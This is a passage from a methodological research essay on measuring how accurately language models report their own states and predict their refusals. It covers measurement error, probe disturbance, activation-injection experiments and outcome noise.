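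3. Judge the overall fit by simulation instead of the standard chi-squared table. When Wichmann and Hill simulated 240 signal strengths with two trials at each, the table led them to reject about 90% of fits that were correct. Self-report experiments often have just one report per request, and in that case the table isn't valid even for very large samples.

4. Look for dependence on earlier reports. If a model answers many questions in one conversation, its previous answers are part of the text it responds to. The researcher can fit one curve to reports that follow a "yes" and another to reports that follow a "no", and can also plot the residuals in the order of the questions to look for drift. If the two curves differ, some of the apparent lapses may come from history, and asking each question in a fresh conversation should remove them.

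5. Refit with a different noise curve and publish both sets of estimates. If λ and γ change a lot, as they would in the symmetric data set, the experiment hasn't measured the lapse rate yet.

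## What happens when the distance itself is measured with error?

Every method so far has treated the distance x as known, but a researcher has to estimate it. Suppose the researcher gives the model each request four times. A request with a true refusal rate of 50% will draw either no refusals or four refusals one time in eight, making it look like a clear case. If the researcher adds 0.5 to both the refusal count and the compliance count, then converts them to log-odds, the estimates for such a request scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. With twenty tries, the standard deviation falls to about 0.45. Distances estimated from a signal inside the model contain errors too.

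Errors in the measured distance can flatten a real cluster around the boundary or make one appear where none exists, depending on where the true labels come from.

### From measured distance to reports

Let W be the measured distance, so that W = x + u, where u is the measurement error. Assume that the true distances follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with standard deviation s. Assume also that u is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and that it is independent of the true distance and of the reporting noise. Statisticians call this classical error. The reliability of the measurement is

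ρ = s²/(s² + τ²)

which is the share of the variance in measured distances that comes from real differences. The examples below use s = 2 and τ = 1, so ρ = 0.8.

Cases close to the boundary are more common than distant ones, so a case that measures +2 is more likely to be a closer case with a positive error than a more distant case with a negative one. If the distributions are normal, the true distances of cases with the same measured distance W have mean ρW and variance ρτ². With ρ = 0.8 and τ = 1, the true distances of cases that measure +2 have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.89.

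The reporter's internal reading adds its own noise, with variance σ². Among cases with the same W, the readings then have mean ρW and variance σ² + ρτ². The reporter answers yes when the reading is above b, so

P(yes at W) = Φ((ρW − b)/√(σ² + ρτ²))

Lapses would squeeze this curve between γ and 1 − λ, as before.

The result is still an ordinary S-shaped curve, so a researcher can't detect the measurement error from its shape. A researcher who mistakes W for x and fits the usual reporting model will estimate the noise as √(σ² + ρτ²)/ρ and the threshold shift as b/ρ. The noise estimate is 1.68 for a reporter with σ = 1 and 1.12 for a reporter with no noise.

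Measurement error can also make an unbiased reporter look biased if the true distances are not centred on the boundary. Suppose the model tends to refuse most of the requests, so that the average true distance is +1. The expected true distance of a case measured at W is then 1 + ρ(W − 1) instead of ρW. With ρ = 0.8, an unbiased reporter will switch from no to yes at W = −0.25, as if it leaned slightly towards predicting refusal.

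### A flattened cluster and a manufactured one

The table gives error rates for unbiased reporters at four measured distances.

| Measured distance | σ = 1, no measurement error | σ = 1, true labels known independently | σ = 0, label taken from the sign of W | σ = 1, label taken from the sign of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
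| 2 | 2% | 11% | 4% | 12% |

A researcher might know the true labels independently if the distance comes from a noisy signal inside the model but the label comes from several hundred tries at each request. Measurement error then flattens the cluster. At W = 0, the error rate falls from 50% to 27%, because many of the cases that measure 0 really lie some way from the boundary, where the reporter does better. The exact rate at W = 0 is

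(1/π)arctan(σ/√(ρτ²))

This is the probability that the true distance and the reporter's reading have opposite signs. With σ = 1, the ratio in the brackets is 1.12, its arctangent is 0.84, and dividing by π gives 0.27.

The missing errors appear further out, where the error rate at W = 2 rises from 2% to 11%. The overall rate stays at about 15% of reports. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flattening in simulated biological experiments with errors in the recorded times. Fitted curves consistently underestimated the height of oscillations, but many smoother systems were hardly affected.

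The flattening is also a warning sign. For any noisy reporter, the merged error rate at the boundary should be one half, so a much lower rate in a narrow bin at W = 0 suggests that the distances are inaccurate, as long as the true labels come from a source other than W.

The labels often come from the same data as the measured distance. In a refusal experiment, the researcher may use the same handful of tries to measure W and to label the request, with "yes" meaning that W is positive. Errors in these labels make even a perfect reporter seem to make mistakes. If the true distance x is +0.3 but the measured distance W is −0.5, the reporter correctly answers yes and the researcher marks the answer wrong. The perfect reporter appears to err 33% of the time at W = 0.5, 19% at 1 and 4% at 2. Its apparent accuracy is 85%, and with a few hundred reports its error-rate curve would pass the trend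 test for clustering.

Fitting the yes and no answers directly against W, instead of scoring them as right or wrong, avoids errors from mislabelling because the formula for P(yes at W) contains no labels. The measurement error still inflates the estimate of σ, but the researcher can correct for this.

### How a sharp shift becomes a hump

Economists know this problem from regression discontinuity designs, which estimate a programme's effect by comparing people just above and just below an eligibility cutoff. For example, a public health insurance scheme may be open only to families below a certain income. The method relies on the jump in eligibility at the cutoff.

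Pei and Shen (2016), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, studied income limits for eligibility when the researcher knows income only from survey answers. Even if the limit is sharp, the probability of being eligible is a smooth S-shaped function of reported income, because any continuous error, however small, removes the jump at the cutoff. They found this pattern in American survey data on Medicaid, where coverage changed gradually with reported income despite the strict limit. A researcher who fits separate lines on the two sides of the cutoff may still find a jump, but it comes from fitting the wrong shape, and the resulting estimate of the programme's effect can be too high or too low.

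The same smoothing can disguise a threshold shift in self-reports. Take a reporter with no noise and b = 0.5. Against the true distance, its error rate is a block, 100% between 0 and 0.5 and zero everywhere else. Against the measured distance, with independent labels, the block becomes a hump:

| Measured distance | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 11% | 17% | 21% | 22% | 18% | 7% |

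The hump extends to both sides of W = 0 and is only slightly lopsided, so it looks much like margin-for-error clustering. The researcher can still find the bias by splitting the errors by true label instead of by the sign of W, because every error is a false "no". This check is unreliable without independent labels. If the labels come from the sign of W, the reporter seems to give false "yes" answers 16% of the time at W = −0.5.

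Economists sometimes deal with such errors by discarding the doubtful cases. In *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, Dong and Kolesár (2023) surveyed papers in leading economics journals that used the design and found that 23% relied on a cutoff variable measured with error, most often because of rounding or grouping. They show that a researcher can analyse the measured variable as if it were exact, provided that it puts every case on the correct side of the cutoff and that average outcomes vary smoothly with it. The result then applies to cases whose measured value is at the cutoff. The researcher may have to remove the cases closest to the cutoff to meet the first condition, leaving a "doughnut" sample. This works only if the error has a known maximum size.

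A doughnut is useful for measuring lapses in self-reports. In the running example, removing all cases with |W| below 2 reduces the share of wrong labels from 15% to about 1%, but discards 63% of the data. A doughnut can't help measure clustering, because it removes the cases where clustering would appear.

### Estimating the size of the error

To correct for the error, the researcher needs to know τ, which is usually found by measuring each case twice. If x is the same both times, the difference between the measurements contains only error, and its variance is twice the error variance of one measurement. Dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 therefore gives τ.

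In *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020) estimated the noise in a blood test that decided whether South African patients with HIV received immediate treatment. Using pairs of measurements from 553 people, they estimated that the noise had a standard deviation of 0.19 in the logarithm of the cell count. They limited the influence of the most extreme differences, because a few outliers can dominate a standard deviation. The noise was large enough that a second test of a patient close to the cutoff would have been almost equally likely to fall on either side.

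For refusals, the researcher can split 20 tries into two sets of ten and compare the two estimates. Averaging the two estimates halves the error variance, so τ, the standard deviation of the error in the average, equals the standard deviation of the differences between the estimates divided by 2.

This method misses any error that the two measurements share. In nutrition research, for example, some people underreport what they eat in every food diary. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) explains that repeated measurements can't reveal such personal errors, or a constant shift or stretch in the whole scale. Keogh and White recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values for these errors. If a researcher words every request the same way, any effect of that wording on refusals cancels out of the differences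 between tries. If the distance is meant to cover the request in general, the repeated tries should use different wordings.

The error may also vary with distance. With 20 tries per request, the standard deviation of the error on the log-odds scale is about 0.45 for a request that the model refuses half the time and about 0.75 for one that it refuses 95% of the time. Keogh and White suggest plotting the standard deviation of each pair of measurements against the pair's mean. If the standard deviation changes with the mean, a different scale may make it more constant. For refusal rates, the arcsine of the square root of the rate has a nearly constant error variance, and it keeps mirror-image rates, such as 5% and 95%, equally far from the boundary.

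A researcher with independent true labels can estimate τ without repeats. The true label is what a perfect reporter would say, so the formula above with σ = 0 and b = 0 gives the probability that it is yes at W. The more often cases appear on the wrong side of the boundary, the larger τ must be. *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* (Mori, 2019) developed this idea for economists. In simulations with 500 cases, a version that assumed normal distributions gave estimates centred on the true value, even when the true distances or the errors were not normal. A version that assumed another error distribution was less reliable when its assumptions were wrong.

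### Correcting the curve

The simplest correction reverses the formula. If the usual reporting model, fitted to W, gives a noise estimate σ′ and a threshold shift b′, then

b = ρb′ and σ² = ρ²σ′² − ρτ²

For the reporter with σ = 1, σ′² is 2.81. Multiplying by ρ² gives 1.8, and subtracting ρτ², which is 0.8, leaves the correct value of 1. If the result is negative, the noise is too small to distinguish from zero, or one of the assumptions is wrong. The correction assumes that the true distances and errors are normally distributed, and it requires a good estimate of τ.

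Regression calibration is a more general method that medical researchers use widely. It replaces each measured distance with the average true distance of cases with that measurement, then fits the model as usual. In the running example, it replaces W with 0.8W. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), the researcher needs either the true value for some cases or a second measurement with independent error. With two measurements, a straight-line regression of the second on the first estimates the replacement values, because the second measurement equals the true distance plus error that averages zero.

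For the reporting model, regression calibration corrects b but not σ. It replaces each measured distance with the average true distance for that measurement, so the spread of true distances around that average, with variance ρτ², still counts as reporting noise. For the reporter with σ = 1, the estimate of σ falls only from 1.68 to 1.34, and the researcher still has to subtract ρτ², here 0.8, from the estimated variance. For a perfect reporter, the estimate is 0.89 instead of zero.

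Logistic regression has the same weakness. Keogh and White note that regression calibration is exact for straight-line relationships but only approximate for logistic curves. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes the approximation as reasonable when neither the slope nor the remaining spread in true values is too large. In simulations for *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016), the method underestimated a steep logistic slope when the reliability was 0.5. Models that report precisely have steep slopes, so regression calibration is least accurate for the models with the best self-knowledge.

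The method also requires non-differential error, which means that once the true distance is known, the measured distance carries no further information about the report. This condition would fail if, for instance, the researcher measured requests more carefully when the model's self-report seemed wrong.

*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) describes SIMEX (simulation–extrapolation), in which the researcher adds more noise to the measurements, observes how the estimate changes, and extends the pattern back to the point of no error. The researcher has to know τ² to locate that point. If τ² = 1, the original data have an error variance of 1, and adding one or two more units raises the total to 2 or 3. The table shows the noise estimate at each total, ignoring chance variation, and the result of extending a quadratic curve through the three values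 back to zero error variance.

| True σ | Error variance 1 (original data) | Error variance 2 | Error variance 3 | Extrapolated to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 2.29 | 2.88 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.73 | 2.29 | 0.45 |

SIMEX works well for the first reporter but poorly for the perfect one, whose noise estimate falls much faster than the quadratic curve as measurement error approaches zero. Extrapolating the square of the noise estimate gives the exact answer in both cases because the distributions in this example are normal. A researcher with real data wouldn't know which curve to use, but could simulate reports to see how much the choice matters.

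A Bayesian analysis jointly models how the reports depend on x, how x varies between cases, and how W depends on x, with priors on the unknown values. This takes more work, but it can include lapses, errors that grow with distance, and true distances that are not normally distributed. It is probably the best choice when the lapse rates matter, because the other methods need extra steps to handle them.

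None of these methods recovers the true distance of any particular case. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out that a correction can remove the bias but makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample, so the experiment needs more reports.

### Why splitting the measurements doesn't fix the labels

A manufactured cluster can still appear if the researcher uses half of the tries to set the label and the other half to measure the distance. The errors in the two halves are independent, so an unlucky run of refusals can no longer affect both. But some requests are still labeled wrongly, and most of those are close to the boundary.

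In the running example, each half has an error variance of 2 instead of 1. Suppose a perfect reporter answers about every request, and the researcher takes the labels from one half and the distances from the other. The reporter will seem to be wrong 28% of the time at a measured distance of 0, 20% at 2 and 7% at 4. The curve is flatter than before, but it still looks like clustering. The overall share of wrong labels rises from 15% to 20%, because each label is now based on half as many tries.

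The label errors are also harder to correct than the errors in W. They are common close to the boundary and rare far from it, so a single flip rate can't describe them. They are linked to the reports, which vary most near the boundary. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* found a related problem in autism research. When researchers divided an imprecise measure of exposure into "high" and "low" at an extreme cutoff, misclassification rates differed noticeably between people with and without the outcome.

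Splitting the tries is still useful for estimating τ. For the labels, the researcher can make many more tries at the requests near the boundary, or fit the yes and no answers directly without labels.

### When the true value scatters around the set one

In classical error, measurements scatter around the true value, while in Berkson error, true values scatter around the recorded value. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* gives the typical case of Berkson error, in which researchers assign everyone in a group the group's average exposure and individuals' true exposures vary around it. Sherlock and colleagues use the example of asbestos workers whose estimated exposure is based on their years at a site, although they worked on different days and in different places.

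This kind of error occurs when a researcher assigns the average refusal tendency for a topic, such as lock-picking, to every request about that topic. It can also occur when a researcher sets the distance by intervening on the model and the effect varies from case to case.

With Berkson error, x = W + u, and u is independent of W. Cases with the same W then have an average true distance of exactly W, so there is nothing to shrink:

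P(yes at W) = Φ((W − b)/√(σ² + τ²))

The estimate of b is now correct without adjustment, and only the noise estimate is too high. With σ = 1 and τ = 1, the noise estimate is 1.41, and subtracting τ² from the fitted variance corrects it. Applying the classical correction to b by mistake would turn a shift of 0.5 into 0.4. Labels based on the sign of W are no more reliable than before, because a perfect reporter would still seem wrong 31% of the time at W = 0.5 and 16% at W = 1.

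Reading the set value repeatedly doesn't help to estimate τ here, since the number on the dial is the same each time. The researcher has to measure the actual distance in at least some cases.

### When asking the question moves the state

All these corrections assume that x stays the same while the researcher measures it and while the model reports on it. The experiments in *Don't Ask* suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong for a model's internal states.

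The study examined four states, which the researchers called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state, they built a probe, which is a direction in the model's internal activity. For wellbeing, they told the model to answer neutral questions happily or sadly and took the difference between the average activity in the two cases. The probe score measures how far the activity at a given moment lies towards "happy".

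The researchers checked the probes in two ways. First, they pushed each model's activity in one direction or the other and asked a separate model which of the two responses sounded, for instance, happier. It chose the expected response between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. Second, they told the models to respond in a particular way during a conversation. The probe scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, significantly in 31.

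Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every reply, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". The original conversation continued without the question, so they could compare the probe score at the start of the answer with the score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

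The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations of the undisturbed score. A question about the length of the previous response, which has nothing to do with feelings, moved it just as far. The ranking of the scores also changed, so the researcher can't correct the shift by subtracting a constant. The undisturbed scores at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between the score after the question and the undisturbed score was only 0.12, so they shared about 1% of their variance.

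The ratings mostly followed the state after the question. In the combinations with a significant positive relationship, the probe score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the score at the start of the answer explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

An experiment on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives some evidence about the cause. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along a probe only before the question, its ratings hardly changed, except for focus, which changed 29% as much as when they pushed throughout. Pushing from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the effect of pushing throughout.

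A question about "right now" could refer to the state after the question, which would make the ratings right to follow that state. The researchers also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response, but this strengthened the ratings' relationship with the earlier state only slightly, and the relationship stayed weak for all four states. The ratings weren't very specific either, since a rating related most strongly to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

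The study is limited because its probes may measure the mood that a model expresses in its text instead of a separate inner state, and because all its questions used the same format. Within the range of sizes tested, larger models' ratings did not follow the earlier state more closely than smaller models' ratings did, but much larger models might behave differently.

For an error-rate curve, researchers should therefore measure the distance before asking the question, or in a copy of the conversation where nobody asks it. Such copies are easy to make with a language model, though impossible with a person. In a refusal experiment, researchers should measure refusal rates in conversations that don't ask for a prediction. If they measure the distance after the question, the curve shows how well the report matches a state that the question helped produce. The model may then look well informed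 about itself even though its report has little to do with its earlier state.

### Errors that the distance and the report share

*Don't Ask* acknowledges another problem with a reading taken at the start of the answer. The same step of computation produces both the probe score and the rating, so the probe may partly pick up the rating itself. The measurement error u and the reporting noise may also have a common cause, such as a word in the request that distorts both the probe score and the report. The corrections above then fail because they assume the two errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the running example with σ = 1, the uncorrected noise estimate is 1.08 instead of 1.68. Subtracting ρτ² then leaves a variance slightly below zero, so the correction makes a noisy reporter look perfect. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and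 exposure* (2018) develops a method for such errors in linear regression, but a yes-or-no report would need its own version. A practical safeguard is to add a second measure of distance that is unlikely to share the report's errors, such as a count of refusals, and check whether it leads to the same estimate of σ as the probe.

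## What do experiments show when the experimenter sets the distance?

A researcher who studies refusals has to estimate each distance from a limited number of tries. In injection experiments, the researcher chooses it, using a method called activation steering. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher takes a direction v in this space, usually the pattern for a concept, scales it to length 1, and adds a multiple of it to the numbers h at one layer:

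h → h + αv

The strength α is the size of the change. The researcher knows it before the model produces any output, so it has no sampling error and the model's answers can't influence it. The remaining error is Berkson error, because the same α may affect one sentence more than another.

### Which injection is stronger?

Asking a model whether it received an injection gives only half of an error-rate curve, because injections can vary in strength but every trial without one has a strength of zero. Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by injecting the same vector into two sentences and asking Llama 3.1 8B which injection was stronger. This also avoided the tendency to answer yes that had spoiled their yes/no test. The signed distance can then be x = α₁ − α₂, the difference between the two strengths. The boundary is at x = 0, where the strengths are equal, and the correct answer is "1"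 when x is positive and "2" when x is negative.

Each trial had two parts. In the first, sentence 1 might receive strength 7 and sentence 2 strength 3. The researchers then swapped the strengths in the second. Swapping cancels any preference for a position, since a model that always answers "1" is right in only one of the two parts and scores 50%. The researchers also measured the model's preference without any injection and subtracted it from the scores for "1" and "2". They tested 15 layers and four pairs of strengths, with 600 answers for each combination.

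At layer 3, the model chose correctly 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% of the time for 2 and 6. It did worse for 3 and 5 than for 3 and 7, as clustering predicts, because the smaller difference lies closer to the boundary. Accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 10 and averaged 47% across layers 15 to 30.

The distance can't depend only on the difference in strength, which is 4 for both pairs, yet the model did ten percentage points better on 3 and 7 than on 2 and 6. That gap would be about four standard errors if the 600 answers for each pair were independent, but they came from only ten vectors, so the true uncertainty is larger. The ratio of the strengths doesn't explain the gap either, because it is higher for 2 and 6, which should then have been the easier pair. If the model's internal reading grew faster than α, 3 and 7 would be easier than 2 and 6, but 4 and 8 should have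 been easier still, and no pair at any layer did better than 83%. An S-shaped response, with the reading rising fastest at middling strengths, would fit the results, but so would many other curves.

A better design would keep one sentence at a fixed strength, say 5, and vary the other from 3 to 7 in small steps. The cases would then rank the same way whether distance is measured as a difference, a ratio or something else that rises with strength. The design would also include cases near the boundary, which the original experiment lacked because its smallest difference was 2. The researcher should plot the two orders separately, because averaging them merges the two sides of the boundary and hides any bias.

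In their follow-up on fine-tuning, Hahami and colleagues used three pairs of strengths: 1 and 5, 2 and 10, and 10 and 50. The ratio is 5 in every pair while the difference grows from 4 to 40, so the accuracy for each pair could show whether ratio or difference matters more. But the published figures are averages and peaks over all pairs and layers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 8B's accuracy peaked at 100% but averaged 44.1%, and Llama 1B's peaked at 49.9% and averaged 30.2%.

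A preference for one position can't produce averages that far below 50% if each answer counts separately, as the stated chance level of 50% implies. Noise, a threshold shift and lapses can't either, since none of them brings average accuracy across the two orders below 50%. The model must often have picked the sentence with the weaker injection. A strength of 50 may distort a sentence so badly that the model picks the other one. Errors would then increase with distance at high strengths, and averaging over all strengths would hide this increase.

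### Strength, layer and direction

Other experiments inject one item in a list and ask the model which one it was. Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used nine sentences and OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injected one of ten single tokens in three models and also allowed the answer "none". Random guessing gives 10% or 11% accuracy.

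| Experiment | Layer | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5 | 88% |
| Same model | 3 | 5 | 76% |
| Same model | 4 | 8 | 65% |
| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 4 × activation size | 90% |
| Same model | 6 | 4 × activation size | 38% |
| Zou and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 3 | 3 × activation size | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 6 × activation size | 72% |
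| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 5 × activation size | 84% |

These are average accuracies at particular settings, not error-rate curves. Hahami and colleagues come closest to a curve, with seven strengths from 2 to 20 at each of 11 layers. Moderate strengths worked best, so a stronger injection did not always mean fewer errors. Zou and colleagues' figures describe favourable cases, because they tested strengths from 1 to 8 only to choose the best setting for each model, and they kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately.

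Accuracy depends heavily on the injection layer and declines with depth. Activations tend to grow across layers, so a fixed α disturbs later layers less. That can't be the only reason for the decline, because Rubin and colleagues scaled their injections to the activations and accuracy still fell from 90% to 38%. Hahami and colleagues found that the injected component fades as later layers process it. They also found that the correct answer takes many layers to form. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, they could read the correct answer from the model's activity 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A late injection leaves the model too few layers to work out the answer.

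The same injection can also produce very different error rates in the same model at different stages of training. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to locate the altered sentence from OLMo's activity just before the model answered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. OLMo's activity already contained the sentence's location early in training, so the early errors came from the model's failure to use that information.

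The direction of the injected vector also affects accuracy. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell to 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for Llama and 0% for Gemma. The models named a position about as often as they did with no injection. Among concept vectors, accuracy depended more on how well the change matched what certain model components respond to than on the size of the change.

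OLMo's results seem to contradict this. Half of Rubin and colleagues' injections were in random directions, so even if OLMo located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones to reach 89.6% overall. The tasks may explain the difference. Rubin and colleagues altered every word of a sentence and made the model choose a sentence, whereas Zou and colleagues altered a single token and let the model answer "none". A weak effect might be enough for the model to pick the right sentence but not enough to stop it from answering "none".

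If a researcher pools directions that the model reads well with directions it hardly reads, some errors will persist however strong the injection is, and a mixture model will count them as lapses. It is safer to fit a separate curve for each direction, or to let the effect of strength vary by direction in a hierarchical model.

### When strong injections damage the answers

Lederman and Mahowald published detection rates at each strength, with Wilson intervals, for 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. These rates form a curve, but only for yes cases. Averaged over strengths, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen, depending on the layer, and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama.

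Nearly all the errors were missed injections. Even at the best layer, Qwen missed 46% of injections, but neither model reported one in any of its few control trials. If the boundary lies at zero strength, the control trials are on it, and an unbiased reporter would report an injection in about half of them. The pattern therefore looks like a threshold shift, with the models reporting a disturbance only when it is fairly strong.

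Strong injections also made many answers garbled or irrelevant. Lederman and Mahowald left these answers out, which is reasonable because they contain no usable report, but the remaining answers are a selected sample. If only 20% of answers at one setting were coherent and half of those reported a detection, the published rate would be 50%. Had the other 80% been coherent too, the overall rate might have been anywhere from 10% to 90%. The injections that garble the text may be the ones with the greatest effect, so there is no reason to expect the missing answers to resemble the others.

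The choice of strengths also selects the data. For the main results, Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and at least 25% reported a detection at the best layer. For Llama, this left strengths 7 to 10 out of a range from 3 to 11. At strengths 3 to 6, detection stayed below 25% even at the best layer, and at 11 coherence almost disappeared. The rule makes sense for a study of how detection works, but it would be harmful for an error-rate curve, because it removes the weak injections, which are closest to the boundary, for producing many errors. The paper shows the weaker strengths separately, and a curve should include them.

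One remedy is to report the share of coherent answers next to each detection rate, and the lowest and highest rates that the missing answers would allow. Another is to compare the model's scores for a fixed list of answers, as the studies of location did, so that every trial yields an answer. But damage from a strong injection then appears as wrong answers far from the boundary, which could be mistaken for lapses. A control task at the same strength, such as asking which sentence mentions a dog, would show whether the model can still answer simple questions.

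Even an injection that does no visible damage may not resemble a state that arises naturally. Singh and colleagues gave models a choice of three answers: no intervention, altered text or altered activations. The models could not reliably tell the two kinds of alteration apart, which is consistent with the idea that they detect only that something is unusual. A mild tendency to refuse a request is not unusual in this way, so a model might notice injections well but report such a tendency poorly.

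### Setting the cut-off on a natural state

In neurofeedback, people see a live measurement of their own brain activity and learn to recognize or change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models. The adapted method avoids the problem of artificial states because it doesn't disturb the model's activations. The researcher chooses a direction and a cut-off, and ordinary sentences fall at various distances from the cut-off.

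The sentences described moral or immoral behaviour in the first person. For each one, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the sentence at one layer and measured how far the average lay along the chosen direction. They labelled the sentence 1 if this value, a, was above the median and 0 otherwise. They then gave the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. They told it in the prompt that the label was a score of its own "brain" activation, but not which direction the score measured.

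The researchers compared two types of direction. The first came from a logistic regression that separated moral from immoral sentences, so it had a clear meaning. The second type consisted of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, second most, and so on. Most of these had no obvious meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B did best on the regression direction, where accuracy rose quickly with the number of examples and then levelled off. It also learned to report the principal components to some extent, with better results on the early ones, which account for more of the variation. For every component, it fell well short of an ideal observer, a classifier with full access to the activations. As with the probe on OLMo, the activations contained more information than the reports reflected.

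The results are averaged over all sentences, so they don't show how errors depend on distance from the cut-off. For example, if the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an accuracy of 75% could come from a reporter with σ = 1 or from one that reads the activation perfectly but answers by coin flip half the time.

The experiment already produces everything needed to separate these patterns:

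1. Calculate x = (a − θ)/s for each new sentence, where θ is the cut-off and s is the standard deviation of a for that direction and layer.

2. Count the wrong labels in signed bins, separately for each direction and layer. The median cut-off puts half of the sentences on each side, so neither side will be short of data.

3. Fit a curve to the difference between the model's scores for "1" and "0". This difference contains more information than the label alone, and the value of x at which it crosses zero estimates the threshold shift, b.

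4. Draw the same curve for a classifier trained on the same examples that the model saw, and repeat the analysis with more examples.

The last step matters because errors could cluster at the cut-off even if the model reads its activations perfectly. The model has to infer the direction from the examples, and it may infer a slightly different one. If positions along the two directions have a correlation of 0.8 and activations are normally distributed, the model would make errors 37% of the time at distance 0.25, 9% at distance 1 and 0.4% at distance 2. Reporting noise can produce the same pattern. A classifier given the same examples also has to infer the direction, so clustering beyond the classifier's is better evidence of noise in the model's access to its own state. If the extra clustering shrinks as the number of examples grows, the model was probably still learning the direction.

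The labels for the regression direction are related to whether the sentence describes something immoral, so a model could do well by judging the text, without using information about its own activations. Giving the same sentences and labels to a different model would show how much of the accuracy comes from the text.

### A hint of clustering

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied neurofeedback to a more complicated state. They asked a model factual questions, often after a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how often they could decode each candidate answer, "Paris" or "New York", from the model's activity as it reasoned. They divided these scores into low, middle and high, gave the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label others.

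With three classes, guessing is right about 33% of the time. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 42% to 48% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 46% to 54%. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Llama scored only 34% to 35%. Its internal scores on that task were bunched together, which would put many cases near a boundary between classes. Clustering would explain the poor result, but so would a weak measurement of the state.

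To test whether the labels were based on the text alone, the researchers injected activity that encoded the false answer and left the question unchanged. Gemma then labelled the false answer "high" 47% of the time on factual questions, up from 17%. For Llama, the figure rose from 7% to 24%. The labels therefore depend partly on the internal state. The published figures show how the labels changed but not whether they matched the new state, so they don't give an error rate at each injection strength.

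All of these results are averages, but the researchers also repeated the factual test on Llama with two and four classes, which gives some indirect evidence about where the errors fall. If the errors were uniform noise, the model would identify the class in a share s of cases and pick at random in the rest. Its accuracy with k classes would then be s + (1 − s)/k, with the same s for any k.

| Classes | Accuracy, true answer | Implied s | Accuracy, false answer | Implied s |
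|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 34% | 68% | 36% |
| 3 | 46% | 19% | 54% | 31% |
| 4 | 28% | 4% | 38% | 17% |

The implied share falls as the number of classes rises, which counts against simple uniform noise. Clustering would produce this fall, because each extra class adds a boundary and puts more cases close to one. But this evidence is weak because a finer division is harder to learn from examples, the classes may not have been equally common among the test questions, and the two-class accuracies varied considerably between runs (standard deviations of 7 and 12 percentage points). Plotting the errors against distance from the nearest class boundary would be a much more direct test.

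## When does unpredictable behaviour look like poor self-knowledge?

A model that refuses a request 60% of the time could estimate that rate exactly and still predict its next response wrongly 40% of the time. The variation in behaviour that causes these errors is outcome noise. The errors are most common near the boundary, as in margin-for-error clustering, so a model with perfect self-knowledge can look as if it can't tell close cases apart.

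Let p be the probability that the model refuses a request in a fresh conversation. A prediction of "yes" fails with probability 1 − p and a prediction of "no" fails with probability p, so the better of the two fails with probability

min(p, 1 − p)

This floor is zero when the model always does the same thing and rises to 50% at p = 1/2. Switching between answers doesn't lower it, because a reporter that says yes with probability q fails with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is linear in q and so is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. Averaged over all requests, the floor is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, as Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*.

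Imperfect self-knowledge adds to the floor. Write m for min(p, 1 − p), and suppose the reporter is wrong about the model's usual behaviour with probability e. If its mistakes are independent of how the next response turns out, its prediction fails with probability

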